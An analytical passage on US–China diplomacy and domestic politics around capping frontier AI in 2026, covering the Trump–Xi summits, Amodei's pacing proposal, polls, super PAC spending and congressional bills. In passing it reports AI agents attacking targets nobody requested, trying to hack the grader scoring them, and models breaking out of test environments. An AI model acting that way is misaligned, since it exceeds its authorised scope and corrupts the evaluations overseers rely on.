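None of the detailed accounts of the May cancellation mentions anyone warning Trump that he would be breaking his 2025 promise. Sacks argued that the policy would do harm, which either counts toward P, the political cost of the policy itself, or lowers G, the president's expected gain. The cancellation is therefore an uncertain guide to how Trump would treat a cap. The order would have slowed only American companies, which gave a president worried about China a reason to reject it that would apply less to an agreement binding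 both countries.

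## AI at the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump backed out of the May draft on testing partly because he thought it could weaken America's lead over China, whereas an agreement with Beijing could slow both countries at once. He met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. These meetings are the closest thing so far to a test of whether the 2025 pledge would prevent a cap on frontier AI. The two leaders agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these commitments limits how capable a model may become.

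### Beijing in May

Relations were tense when Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Kratsios alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite imagery that helped Iran strike US forces.

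According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the leaders discussed AI only lightly at the summit, and neither government's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), began instead with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

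Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Bessent was the first to mention the agreement, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed it on 19 May, as The Standard reported in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Guo described the aims only in very broad terms, as promoting the technology's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

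The official US summary probably left out a dialogue on AI because the leaders had settled too little to announce, rather than because Trump was afraid of looking soft. China's readout included just as little about technology, and Xi has no election to worry about.

Outside experts mostly expected modest results. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted few major new deals and judged strategic competition unchanged. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful and credited the meeting with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

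### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, before the next meeting, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable, a proposal close to a cap.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become much faster since roughly the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of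 dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
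3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Pacing would still be a cap in the sense used here, because it would limit how fast models may advance. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer.

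Amodei also gave Trump a way to reconcile a slowdown with AI dominance. He wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the United States' lead, and he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. A president could have presented the package as tough on China while being careful about AI at home.

*'All Together Now' in AI*, a newsletter by Parekh (2026), recorded that the heads of the other leading developers, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, had publicly agreed by that night. It also listed Microsoft's chief executive as a supporter. Huang, then head of Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, and Parekh sided with him. Neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea.

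China's commerce ministry openly attacked the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, noted that the essay had also called for a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. The ministry had reason to object to those demands whatever it thought of slowing down, so its reaction is weak evidence about how China would receive an equal limit. The reaction does show how hard it is to write one package for both Washington and Beijing, because the chip controls that might win over American hawks gave Beijing its easiest grounds for complaint.

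### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the idea of new restraints in the days before Xi's visit and during it. On 21 September he posted that AI would be bigger than the internet and that he would not stifle it (Bolt, 2026, *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet*). He also claimed that month that the United States was leading China and everyone else (quoted in Rendall et al.).

The next day he told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", since "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, found no official transcript and warned that news organisations' versions of the speech differed in places, but the main points are clear enough. Trump promised to support the technology's development, not restrain it,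 and refused to accept any global control. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, reported that Trump intended the country to keep racing to become the undisputed leader. Less than a week earlier, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

By 24 September, when he received Xi at the White House, Trump had also posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Taken literally, that would mean freezing frontier development, and a future president could quote it to defend a freeze. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) read it as a sign that he still opposed guardrails, which fits his other statements that week.

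These statements went further than the 2025 pledge, which set dominance as the goal but left the means open. At the UN, Trump ruled out one of those means by promising never to accept global control of AI. Vague promises are easy to escape, as Snyder and Borghard found with military threats, but critics could more easily tell when a president had broken this more specific one.

A president could still argue that a two-country agreement, with American inspectors in Chinese data centres, is not global control. That argument would be harder to make about the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, under which the United States and China would lead a wider coalition.

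Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", complicates matters further. AI researchers normally use the term for a future technology, which the draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building too early. An opponent could easily point out that Trump has promised to win something with the same name as what the treaty would forbid. However, Trump applies the term to all AI, including the models people already use, so a president could equally claim that America had won super intelligence years ago and could now be careful.

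In his remarks that week, Trump was more likely answering the calls for restraint at home than trying to gain leverage over Xi. Fearon's theory suggests that a leader might deliberately make backing down more politically damaging just before a negotiation. Xi might then have conceded more if he believed that Trump could not retreat. But this tactic makes sense only if Trump wanted a concession on AI, and he did not ask China for one in anything he said that week.

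### Washington in September

Few observers expected a cap. On the day of the UN speech, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible. Bessent had discussed one such idea, a communication channel for AI incidents, at preparatory talks the previous weekend.

The two governments published separate accounts. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose passage on AI appears in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese one is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

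| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Change of name | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not among the eight outcomes |

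The American and Chinese documents match almost exactly in substance, but only the American one uses Trump's vocabulary. If Trump could get a Chinese commitment described one way in Washington and another in Beijing, he or a successor could probably do the same with a cap on frontier AI, calling it dominance at home while Xi called it equality. Using different names for a dialogue does little harm, but inspectors checking a cap would need a single agreed text.

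ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought regular contact between officials could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy alone. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported analysts' hopes that the new working groups would help prevent disputes from escalating.

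The incident channel comes into use only after something has gone wrong, so it does not limit development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two governments kept building long-range missiles after that and first agreed to limit them nine years later.

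The channel could still eventually make a cap easier to defend. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, respondents readily forgave a president who backed down because of new information. A warning from China or the United States about a model that had escaped control would be new information of that kind. It would have to become public to persuade voters, but governments tend to keep such messages secret.

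### "Under human control"

Xi sounded more willing than Trump to accept limits on AI. At the White House on 24 September, he said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and to keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times described the leaders' remarks that day as the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

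According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have more reason to cooperate, and should guard together against its misuse. After the summit, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi repeated the point about misuse, The New Indian Express reported in *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). This position was consistent with Chinese officials' calls in May for joint work on governance.

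The speech's reference to "human control" also committed China to little. A company can keep humans in control of a model, or believe that it does, while training a stronger one, so "human control" by itself does not limit capability or compute. Neither government's list of outcomes mentions inspections. A Chinese leader could have made the same speech whether he intended to respect a cap or to cheat, so American officials could learn little from it.

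They had other reasons for doubt. Kratsios had accused Chinese entities of stealing American models, and Bessent later spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. China also has the most to gain if the leading country slows down. Xi said in the same talks that each country should develop its strengths instead of putting up defences against the other, which sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip sales. An American hawk could reasonably suspect that Xi wanted both the chips and a slower rival.

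These doubts do not prove that Xi was insincere. Governments often begin with principles and leave the details to negotiators, and the United States gave him no detailed proposal to accept or reject. American officials could have tested his sincerity by asking for a demanding commitment, such as registering large data centres or letting inspectors count chips, and they would have learned more from a refusal than from months of speeches.

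According to Sputnik, Trump replied to Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Two days earlier, he had told the UN that he would not rein AI in. A leader who feared his own supporters would behave this way, tough in public and flexible in private. But leaders are often polite to their guests, Chinese accounts may make Trump sound friendlier than he was, and he could favour dialogue while opposing any limit.

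### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent first said the understanding was that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview he spoke only of launching a major operation.

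Suppose a general orders an attack and sends out a hundred drones, each of which picks its own targets. The drones would violate the first version, because they make military decisions without a human, but they might well comply with the later ones, because a human launched the operation. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

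Even the strictest version of the understanding would restrict only what armed forces do with AI. Both countries could train models of any size, and a general could use the strongest of them to plan an operation as long as a human approved it. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

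Biden and Xi had set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials had also held talks on AI in Geneva that May. Trump's agreements of 2026 extend human involvement to other military action, at least by Bessent's account, and add the incident channel. Trump, who talked constantly about dominance, therefore got slightly further with China than Biden, who had talked about leadership and shared safety principles. This is not a controlled comparison, because AI had become much more capable in between, which gave both governments more reason to agree. But there is little sign that the rhetoric prevented small agreements.

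### Why there was no cap

The first difficulty in explaining Trump's refusal is that China did not offer him a cap. In September he turned down a general idea from American executives. The meetings cannot show how he would have responded to a cap that China had signed and inspectors would verify. Still, each possible motive should have left different evidence.

Pressure from AI developers explains the September decision poorly. In May, Trump abandoned the testing order after Sacks raised concerns about its effect on the industry. In September, several of the most important developers publicly asked to go slower, and he still refused. The rest of the industry may have pressed him to refuse, since Nvidia had not changed its view and suppliers and investors had a great deal to lose. A company may also support a slowdown in public without spending money or calling in favours to get one. Still,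 the companies that a cap would bind most directly had made it easier for him to act.

The pledge alone also explains little. If Trump's only problem had been the broken promise, he should have welcomed Amodei's suggestion that a slowdown could preserve the American lead, or at least kept quiet until he had heard from Xi. Instead, he repeated the promise before the UN and made it more specific, which would be strange if he felt trapped by it.

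Conviction explains Trump's statements better. He talked about winning in posts, at the UN and before meeting Xi, and Berkowitz summarised his view as that beating China is what matters most in AI. Someone who sincerely cares about national power should arguably take notice when AI agents begin attacking computers on their own, but Trump could have considered the incident too minor to justify slowing the whole industry. In June his officials had restricted Anthropic's models within days of release, when they saw a specific danger. He seems more willing to act against a particular model than to accept that progress itself is too fast.

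Distrust of China would have been enough reason to refuse even without any of this. Amodei, the best-known advocate of the slowdown, wrote that governments must take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously, and put coordination with authoritarian countries last among his steps.

Some made-up numbers show how much the president's decision depends on inspection. Suppose a cap brings the president a gain of 10 if China complies and a loss of 6 if China cheats, while P, the political cost of the policy itself, is 4 and A, the audience cost, is 2. If the president sees a 30 percent chance that China will comply, the expected gain G is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6, or −1.2, and the president refuses with or without the 2025 pledge. If inspections raise the chance to 80 percent, G is 6.8, which exceeds the total political cost of 6, and the president signs. The pledge changes the decision only when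 the chance of compliance is between 62.5 and 75 percent, where the president would sign if the pledge had not been made.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes verification, but neither government publicly proposed inspections in 2026 that might have brought a president anywhere near that range. The best explanations for the outcome are therefore Trump's belief in the race and the lack of a verifiable offer. It is impossible to say which mattered more, because he never had to choose between that belief and a deal he could check.

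### Did anyone complain?

Bessent did not mention voters or Congress in his remarks on the November understanding. He justified the American lead on security grounds, as a defence against cyberattacks. This is only weak evidence that fear of a backlash did not shape the talks, because officials rarely admit to fearing their own supporters.

The Treasury Secretary volunteered the news of the understanding in a television interview, where he praised it as a major achievement and insisted that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. He probably did not expect trouble, since he raised the subject himself, but his reassurance suggests he knew that some viewers would dislike any agreement that might slow American companies.

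The Associated Press and Axios reports on the September summit, and the Reuters report in November, mention no protest over the modest agreements from Republicans in Congress or Trump's supporters. All three appeared within about two days of the events, so they would not have covered any later reaction. The Commerce Department also tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, which may have reassured hawks.

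The lack of protest is good news for a president who wants more talks with China, but it tells us little about how people would react to a cap. Mattes and Weeks found that Americans trust a hawk who makes a conciliatory gesture, and these gestures did not reduce any company's sales or delay any model. Critics had little to attack, since it would have been hard to argue that a telephone line surrendered American dominance.

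Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the fate of their trade truce. If either side proposed there that the two countries monitor each other's data centres, Trump's response would show whether he is driven more by distrust of China or by a desire to win the AI race, which has been unclear in 2026. He would have a reason to consider the proposal only if distrust were the stronger motive.

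## Voters, donors and Congress in the 2026 election year

Trump's agreements with Xi drew little visible protest, but they required nothing of American companies. A cap on frontier AI would give opponents much more to object to. Voters could turn against the president's party, donors could fund a campaign against the cap, and Congress could reject the agreement or refuse to pass the laws needed to enforce it. Trump cannot run for president again, so voters could punish him only by rejecting other Republicans, and the next national election is not until November 2028.

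### Caution or a lead over China

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a December 2025 Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI. Eight in ten favoured developing it carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, though most Republicans still chose caution. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran the poll together, so neither party's pollsters controlled the wording. But caution was easy to choose because the careful option, as Balara reports it, did not mention any possible drawbacks.

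*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Democrats favoured such rules more strongly, but more Republicans supported than opposed them. In March 2025 the firm had found that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Voters apparently want both a lead and safety, and most choose safety when they can't have both.

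Trump's own voters are more divided. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* reports on a poll from spring 2026. Among Trump voters who do not identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 54 percent gave priority to making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split 42 percent to 42 percent between that and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards.

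Only 13 percent of Trump's voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market. But Dean Ball, the AI Action Plan's lead author, told POLITICO that Americans "don't actually want to shut the whole thing down". If he is right, a limit set above today's models would be easier to defend than a halt.

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, came closer than the others to asking about a halt. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a June online survey of 1,007 likely voters. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21.

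Support for the ban fell by 42 points when people could choose standards instead. Opponents of a cap could use this by proposing tougher domestic testing as the sensible alternative, without mentioning dominance. A president who supported a cap would then need to explain why testing was not enough.

Party made little difference in that survey, where 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. But the institute describes its no-regulation option as making users responsible for anything illegal, and the fear of losing to China is probably a stronger argument against regulation.

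### A deal with Beijing

Support for negotiating with China depends heavily on how pollsters describe the negotiation. The most favourable result comes from the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Seventy-seven percent supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, 9 percent opposed it, and the rest were unsure.

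In the question's wording, Trump could sit down with China and "force them to agree to American rules". Those rules would stop terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. China makes all the concessions in this description, and nothing in it limits an American model. Rocco's announcement of the result, *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*, called it support for "directly negotiating a set of rules on AI with China", which omits the part about force. The poll does show that most Republicans accept talks with Beijing about AI if Trump conducts them and appears to be winning.

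Support was much lower that same month when Fox News (2026) asked a plainer question, whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Voters favoured coordination by 51 to 49. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The two polls are not strictly comparable, because Fox asked about countries in general and did not mention Trump. But a cap would require coordination with a rival, which is presumably harder to win support for than coordination with friendly countries.

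A president would also have to deal with voters' beliefs about the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. The figure was 54 percent among Republicans and Republican leaners, and 34 percent among Democrats and Democratic leaners.

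Pew also asked which country was ahead. Thirty-six percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and a third were unsure. Even Republicans were more likely to name China than the United States, by 30 percent to 17 percent.

The belief that China is ahead in AI would reverse how some caps look to the public. People who hold it would see a halt as the president agreeing to stay behind, and an equal ceiling as a chance for America to catch up. Trump has repeatedly said that the United States is winning, and a president who wanted a halt would need many more people to believe that.

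Voters rank competition with China below several other goals for AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a September survey in which about eight in ten Americans thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half considered competing with China highly important. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, and 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. He therefore has little popularity on AI to lose by changing course, though some of those who disapprove may be thinking about jobs or data centres.

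### Why the polls cannot measure a broken promise

These answers are mainly evidence about P, the political damage from the policy itself. Among voters as a whole, P looks small and may even be negative, meaning that a cap would win a president more support than it lost.

None of the pollsters measured A, the added political damage from having pledged otherwise, because none asked about a president who had promised dominance. A voter who wants caution might welcome the cap but still think less of a president who had spent years promising the opposite, or might be pleased enough with the cap not to mind the contradiction.

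If breaking the pledge moved 6 percent of any group from approving of the cap to disapproving (an invented figure, half the smaller penalty that Levy and colleagues found), the president's 80 to 20 majority in Fox's December poll would shrink to 74 to 26. Among MAGA voters, a 42 to 42 tie would become a 36 to 48 deficit. The broken promise would matter most inside the president's own movement, which strongly influences the choice of the next Republican nominee.

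Those voters are also the most likely to follow Trump. People often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from their party's leaders, which political scientists call following a party cue. If Trump announced that he had out-negotiated China, many MAGA voters might decide that dominance had always meant a cap. If a Democratic president signed the same agreement, Republican politicians would have strong reason to attack it, and the Republicans who told Pew that American leadership matters would be receptive.

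Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Republican respondents in its poll to choose between two members of the Trump camp. David Sacks had argued, "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Bessent had promised to "make sure that things stay safe". Bessent won by 71 percent to 12. The result hints at how Republican voters might respond when Trump's own side disagrees. Respondents could not simply follow the party, and most preferred safety. But the poll compared slang with a reassuring promise, so the margin exaggerates the difference.

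The small gap between the parties on safety standards suggests that Americans have not yet divided along party lines on AI. A president should not count on this lasting, because the first major agreement to limit frontier AI would attract far more attention than the subject has had so far, and party leaders would then tell voters what to think about it.

### An experiment in seven countries

Making people choose between whole policies is a better method than asking them to rank their values. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, published in July 2026. Each respondent saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, which varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments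 or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

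On the question most relevant to a cap, the 2,012 American respondents showed no clear preference between international and national rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, so the two leading AI powers were the exceptions. This means a cap's safety purpose would probably help an American president win support for it, while its international scope would neither help nor hurt much.

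Lundgren and Tallberg also found that elites, meaning people with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs, still put safety ahead of innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. If that holds in the United States, the people best placed to punish a president are somewhat less cautious about AI than the voters they influence.

The hypothetical proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not the training of stronger models, and they did not name a rival country. Americans who don't object to international rules in general might still object to rules agreed with China. The result therefore suggests a lack of hostility to international limits, but it doesn't show support for a particular deal.

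### Where the AI money went

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

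The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent a large share of their money on the candidacy of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran in a June Democratic primary for a House seat. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The Intercept's count, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), is slightly lower at $21.3 million, about 42 percent of everything the two networks spent in the primaries.

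Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future gained no ally by defeating Bores. Public First had outspent Leading the Future and also lost. Bores said afterwards that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more careful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis in The Intercept, reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

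It spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost their close races.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts crypto and AI spending together. The side backed by this money lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The two industries' groups spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. Much of the money came from crypto companies, so the figures cannot show how AI money did by itself.

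Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voter anger over data centres with helping them in key races. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the losses of Republicans backed by Public First suggest that the national swing mattered more than candidates' positions on AI. Voters who oppose a nearby data centre also may not have a view on frontier models.

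The results show even less about race framing. Spending totals do not reveal what the advertisements contained, and a super PAC can attack a candidate on whatever subject is most likely to hurt them. The advertisements against Bores may have included many warnings about China or none. The election does show that a candidate could support limits on AI, face millions of dollars in hostile spending, and belong to a party that still won.

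### What donors could do to a president

Leading the Future's donors would presumably oppose a cap whatever a president had promised, so their opposition adds to P. They could also add to A by paying to remind voters of the pledge.

The network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and ended the election with just over $20 million, according to Stan. About 150 million people vote in a presidential election, so $20 million is about 13 cents per voter. That is too little to inform the whole country about a broken promise, but it could frighten a few legislators, since the campaign against Bores cost much less. The donors can also give again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, mention an investigation by their publication, Transformer, which found that AI spending in 2028 will far exceed that of the midterms.

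Anthropic and its allies will also have money to spend, and in New York they had more than their opponents. They could run advertisements defending a president who signed a cap, or quote the dangers the president had cited. If both networks spent heavily, voters would hear about the broken promise and the reason for it at the same time, and in Levy's experiment a good reason removed most of the penalty.

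Leading the Future's backers may not stay united. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In early December he and Brockman jointly called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". That falls well short of endorsing a cap, and Brockman remains one of the network's biggest donors. Still, a president would have some chance of persuading some of the industry's donors to stay out of the fight.

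### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a choice Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

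| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
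| Direct limits on the growth of capabilities | Allowed | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a cap. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the compute and other resources they use to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, that would in practice let officials ban fully automated AI research.

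Unlike a fixed ceiling, a limit on growth would let a company keep training larger models every year, so supporters could truthfully deny that they were stopping progress. As a hypothetical example, a company might normally quadruple the compute in its largest training run every year, reaching 64 times the original amount after three years. If CAISI allowed the company only to double its compute each year, it would reach 8 times the original amount. The draft leaves the actual limits to officials.

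To enforce a cap at home, a president would need the power to set such limits. With the SAFE AI Act in force, a president could agree on a growth limit with China and then have CAISI apply it without asking Congress for new authority.

### Republican support

Maloy, who represents a Utah district, is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy argued that companies building the most powerful systems should "show they've done their homework" before wide release. She also praised the bill because it has outsiders check the companies' work and "leaves room for Utah and other states".

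Earlier in 2026 the White House told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed a state AI safety bill, and the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, complained to POLITICO about interference by an "unelected federal bureaucrat". In 2025 another Republican, Senator Marsha Blackburn, had blocked Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, arguing that it would undo protections for children and musicians in Tennessee. Republicans can evidently oppose the administration on AI when they are defending their own state's laws. An international cap gives them no such reason, and some would see it as taking power from the states.

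When the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors announced it, Jacobs talked about models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer talked about warnings from experts. None of the three mentioned China or American leadership. They seem to have thought danger was a better argument than competition, at least among Democrats.

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, had taken the opposite approach in June with a discussion draft they called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they promised a law that "ensures the US leads the world in shaping this technology". Leadership here meant writing good rules, much as it had in Biden's 2023 order.

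Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that that draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Obernolte, who also co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though she says they are still talking.

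Senators were also working on a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that members of both parties might introduce one within days. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This draft was not among the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December. More Republicans may therefore be willing to regulate frontier AI than Maloy's lone sponsorship suggests, provided that federal law overrides state laws.

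### The race as an argument against regulation

Opponents of AI regulation already argue that it risks ceding America's technological lead, and a president would face the same argument over a cap on frontier AI. Swartz says Trump, Cruz and Sacks have made this claim. Some in the industry say the same about a federal AI agency and mandatory safety tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

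These claims are about what regulation would do, so they would create an audience cost only if a critic also accused a president of breaking a promise. No president has yet backed a binding limit, which would give critics grounds for that accusation, and Congress has not voted on any of the three bills. It is unknown how many Republicans would make the accusation against a president of their own party.

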